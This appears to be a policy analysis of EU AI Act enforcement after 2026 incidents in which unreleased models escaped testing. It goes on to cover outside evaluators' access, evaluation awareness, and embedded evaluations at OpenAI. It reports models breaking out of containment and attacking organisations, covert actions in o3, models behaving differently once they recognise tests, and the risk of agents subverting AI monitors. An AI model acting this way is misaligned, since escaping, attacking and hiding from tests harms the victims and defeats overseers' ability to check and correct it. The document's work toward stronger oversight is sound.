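In the summer of 2026, unreleased models caused trouble outside the companies testing them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model used only inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quoted that finding and warned companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they keep in-house.

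The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 9 October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, she called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

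Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

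An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Pistillo argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally, whether or not anything goes wrong, while the official's theory is that it applies once a model has escaped and affected the market. Pistillo's reading could therefore cover a research agent that stays on the company's servers, but the official's remark would not. If a model escapes during a test before anyone has put it to work, Pistillo's reading of Article 2(8) would seem to favour Scannell. His argument would help the Commission in the Hugging Face case only if OpenAI had already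 been using the research model for its own work, with some link to the EU. Nothing in the official's account or the other public statements suggests that the Commission relied on Apollo's memorandum.

The duty to report incidents may have similar limits. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty might not cover future incidents.

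By early December the Commission had taken no formal position on whether internal use alone brings a model under the Act. Its July 2025 guidelines come closest to one. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

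## How much access outside evaluators should have

The Code normally requires a provider to have outsiders test its most capable models before release, but those outsiders may see very little of a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Apollo has favoured white-box access for years. Its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that testers who look inside a model can learn why it behaves as it does, and so have more confidence in a claim that it is safe. By 2026 Apollo had a more urgent reason to want white-box access, because models had begun to recognise tests.

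### The argument of the May 2026 note

Apollo Research wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The paper's argument starts from the Code's requirement for rigorous, state-of-the-art tests that minimise deception by the model, including tests for loss of control.

The next premise is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behavior, is becoming more common. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Apollo and AVERI attribute this to a general ability to reason about one's own circumstances, which models acquire in training because it helps them achieve goals. If they are right, more capable models will probably be better at spotting tests and at hiding that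 they have spotted them.

The third premise is that black-box testing cannot correct for this, because an evaluator who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the model is safe or has recognised the test. Apollo and AVERI conclude that evaluators need deeper access.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Black-box testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on real users' tasks. That should help, but they would struggle to confirm that it had worked. Apollo and AVERI tell evaluators to assume that models are *always* aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. That is a sensible precaution but too strong as a factual claim. Awareness mainly weakens clean results, which are the ones a company relies on when it releases a model. If a model tries to disable its monitoring during a black-box test, the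 result is alarming whether or not the model suspected a test.

### The kinds of access Apollo wants

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's unedited written reasoning | Whether the model mentions a test or plans to deceive |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a narrow task | Abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out |
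| Reduced-safeguard variants | Test a version with fewer safety measures | Tendencies that safety training suppresses without removing |
| Intermediate activations | Inspect the model's internal states as it produces an answer | Signs of deception or test recognition that never appear in the text |
| Steerable endpoints | Turn an internal representation up or down during a test | Whether behaviour changes when the model treats the test as real |

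Steerable endpoints, the least familiar item, let evaluators alter a model's activations while it works. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in those activations that corresponds to "this is a test" and weaken it. If a model sabotages a task in 2 of 1,000 ordinary runs but in 30 of 1,000 with that pattern weakened, the evaluator has reason to think the ordinary test understated the danger. A careful evaluator would also weaken an unrelated pattern by the same amount, because altering activations can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising a test.

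Apollo and AVERI add a parity rule. If a company's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. So a company that uses steering in its own safety tests would have to offer outsiders a version of it. The rule is practical because the company has already built the tools and cannot easily claim that it is unable to provide them. But the rule rewards companies for doing less, since a company that never examines activations in-house would not have to let outsiders examine them. This is presumably why Apollo also wants a fixed minimum.

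### What the Code says about access

Appendix 3.4 of the Code already contains much of Apollo's list. Under the appendix, adequate access for a provider's in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Gradients show how a small change inside the model would alter its output, and logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

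Appendix 3.5, on outside evaluators, is vaguer about what access they should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Appropriate access can follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes", so a company could offer quite modest access and still claim to comply.

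Apollo and AVERI want guidelines to close this gap by defining state-of-the-art access for outside evaluators. At a minimum, evaluators would get the model's raw chain of thought and activations, fine-tuning access, variants with reduced safeguards, and relevant tools. They would also get steerable endpoints where the company uses steering itself. The guidelines could interpret the existing duty in Article 55 but could not add a new one to the Act.

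### The evidence on evaluation awareness

The strongest evidence in the Apollo and AVERI note comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers measured how often the model acted covertly before and after they edited its reasoning. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two interventions started from different baselines, so each result is comparable only with its own.

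This design addresses a common complaint about scheming evaluations. A 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that many of them "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack control conditions. Here each edited condition has a comparison, and the effect runs in the expected direction both ways. Recognising a test made o3 behave better, but that was far from a complete explanation, because o3 still acted covertly 18.6% of the time with the test-aware reasoning inserted.

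Models that know they are being tested may not always behave better. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly identify an alignment test and then wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions. In some scenarios, models reasoned about the test so elaborately that researchers could not easily tell whether they believed they were being tested. Evaluators therefore can't simply apply a standard correction for test awareness to their results.

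Anthropic's work is relevant to whether reading the chain of thought is enough. Its researchers built detectors, called probes, from the differences in Mythos Preview's activations between contrasting sets of prompts. They also used a tool that turns activations into text. With these methods, they found evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness it had stated. Anthropic later used a related technique, natural language autoencoders, and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never voiced it.

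These figures depend on how accurate the detectors are, and the note gives no error rates. If a probe wrongly flagged 5% of cases, most of a 6.5% reading would be false alarms. A model may also represent the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic's steering experiments provide better evidence on whether models act on these representations. When its researchers suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased.

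The results support some items on Apollo's list better than others. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's raw chain of thought as well as read it, but Apollo and AVERI do not list editing among their minimum forms of access. The Anthropic results support access to activations and steering. None of these experiments tests whether fine-tuning or reduced-safeguard variants help against evaluation awareness, though there are other reasons to want them. The experiments also don't show that outsiders would reach different conclusions from a company's own staff using the same tools, so the case for giving outsiders those tools rests mostly on their independence.

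Access is not enough on its own. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends standardising evaluators' access, but also wants policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable and to strengthen safeguards after release. Those safeguards matter if evaluators never find a reliable way to test models that can tell they are being tested.

### Security and trade secrets

A company has good reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators could work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator could also use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, or leak ways to get around the company's filters. Evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another, a risk that applies to Apollo because its clients compete with one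 another.

One technical safeguard is to have evaluators run approved analyses through an interface that returns results without handing over the model's weights, while the company logs every operation. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, staff screening and secure rooms on the company's premises, which other industries already use. More advanced tools, such as secure enclaves (protected hardware that processes data without exposing it), must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, also treat security as something to design for when evaluators work remotely. Tlaie co-wrote the 2026 paper too, so the two papers are not fully independent.

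Apollo and AVERI say less about security. They suggest isolated evaluation environments and leave the technical details to researchers. Their answer would be more persuasive if they said which safeguards should go with which kind of access.

Charnock and colleagues come closer to this with a scale of three levels, which they match to the Code's wording.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching term in the Code | Possible use |
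|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with limited access to internals | Substantial | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, including gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

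On this scale, Apollo's minimum is higher than the state of the art. Apollo and AVERI include fine-tuning in the minimum, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it at AL3, though they accept that the standards may change. Apollo and AVERI wrote four months later and had newer evidence on evaluation awareness. Still, the AI Office could not adopt both readings. An advantage of the scale is that access can increase with the stakes, so a company doesn't have to give evaluators full access for a minor update.

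Time also limits what evaluators can learn. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. White-box methods take time to build and debug, so an evaluator with full access to activations for only five days may learn less than one with modest access for a month.

Companies have already shared some of this material voluntarily. Developers participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the evaluation organisation access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, but kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed.

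### From deeper access to embedded evaluation

By autumn 2026 Apollo was asking for embedded evaluation as well as better access to finished models. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the developer, with access equivalent to an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't examine a company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

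Apollo Research had already proposed "training-run assessments", in which a third party would examine intermediate versions of a model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The assessments would cover training because a finished model may conceal a tendency that was still visible when it first developed.

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo proposed organising the work around the developer's claims about why its model is safe, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify.

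Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four such claims, all about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's means of aligning and controlling it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

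The third claim depends on the fourth, because clean logs are weak evidence if the model could have reasoned about subversion without leaving a trace. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Jotautaitė (2026) addressed this problem for Apollo with six further claims about monitoring. Developers now rely mainly on AI monitors, built from their own internal models, to watch the agents they use in-house, so an evaluator has to ask whether an agent could subvert its monitor unnoticed.

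### The pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Apollo announced its first attempt. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine all four claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as three other assessors. The agreement gave Apollo "scoped" access, which is weaker than an employee's.

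Apollo will publish two reports, according to statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo may explain publicly how redactions and refusals limited its work. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no subversion or was unable to look for it.

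Such terms were disputed before the pilot began. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. OpenAI said it made the cuts to protect confidential information.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. Transluce, one of the assessors, agreed about its own access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish results on internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because much of the case for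 embedding evaluators concerns models that the public never sees.

The disagreement became public in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said discussions were continuing. The safety group Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the agreed claims. Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

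The access could still grow, since Chen used the word "initial" and the assessment has two stages, the first of which concerns training. But if Meinke's description is accurate and nothing changes, Apollo could test only part of the first claim and say almost nothing about internal use or detection. The dispute also shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, since Apollo can complain or leave but cannot make OpenAI provide anything.

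### What EU law can compel

The Commission has powers that Apollo lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to check whether a provider is complying when the information it has demanded is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

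The wording does not list activations, fine-tuning or steering, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A provider could still dispute whether a particular request was appropriate. Commission guidance on state-of-the-art access would help private evaluators, and it would also give the Office a published standard to cite in such a dispute.

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it would not give Apollo a right of access to models. The experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and an organisation that developers pay to test their models could have trouble meeting that condition. The power applies only to models that the Act covers, and it is uncertain whether those include models used purely in-house.

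An evaluation under Article 92 also differs from an embedded one. The Office requests access to a particular model for a stated purpose, whereas embedded evaluators follow development as it happens and can talk to the people doing it. Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the laboratories, which would bring the EU much closer to what Apollo wants. Article 92 has no provision for stationing officials at a company, so a permanent presence would probably require the company's consent or new legislation. Most of these laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter premises.
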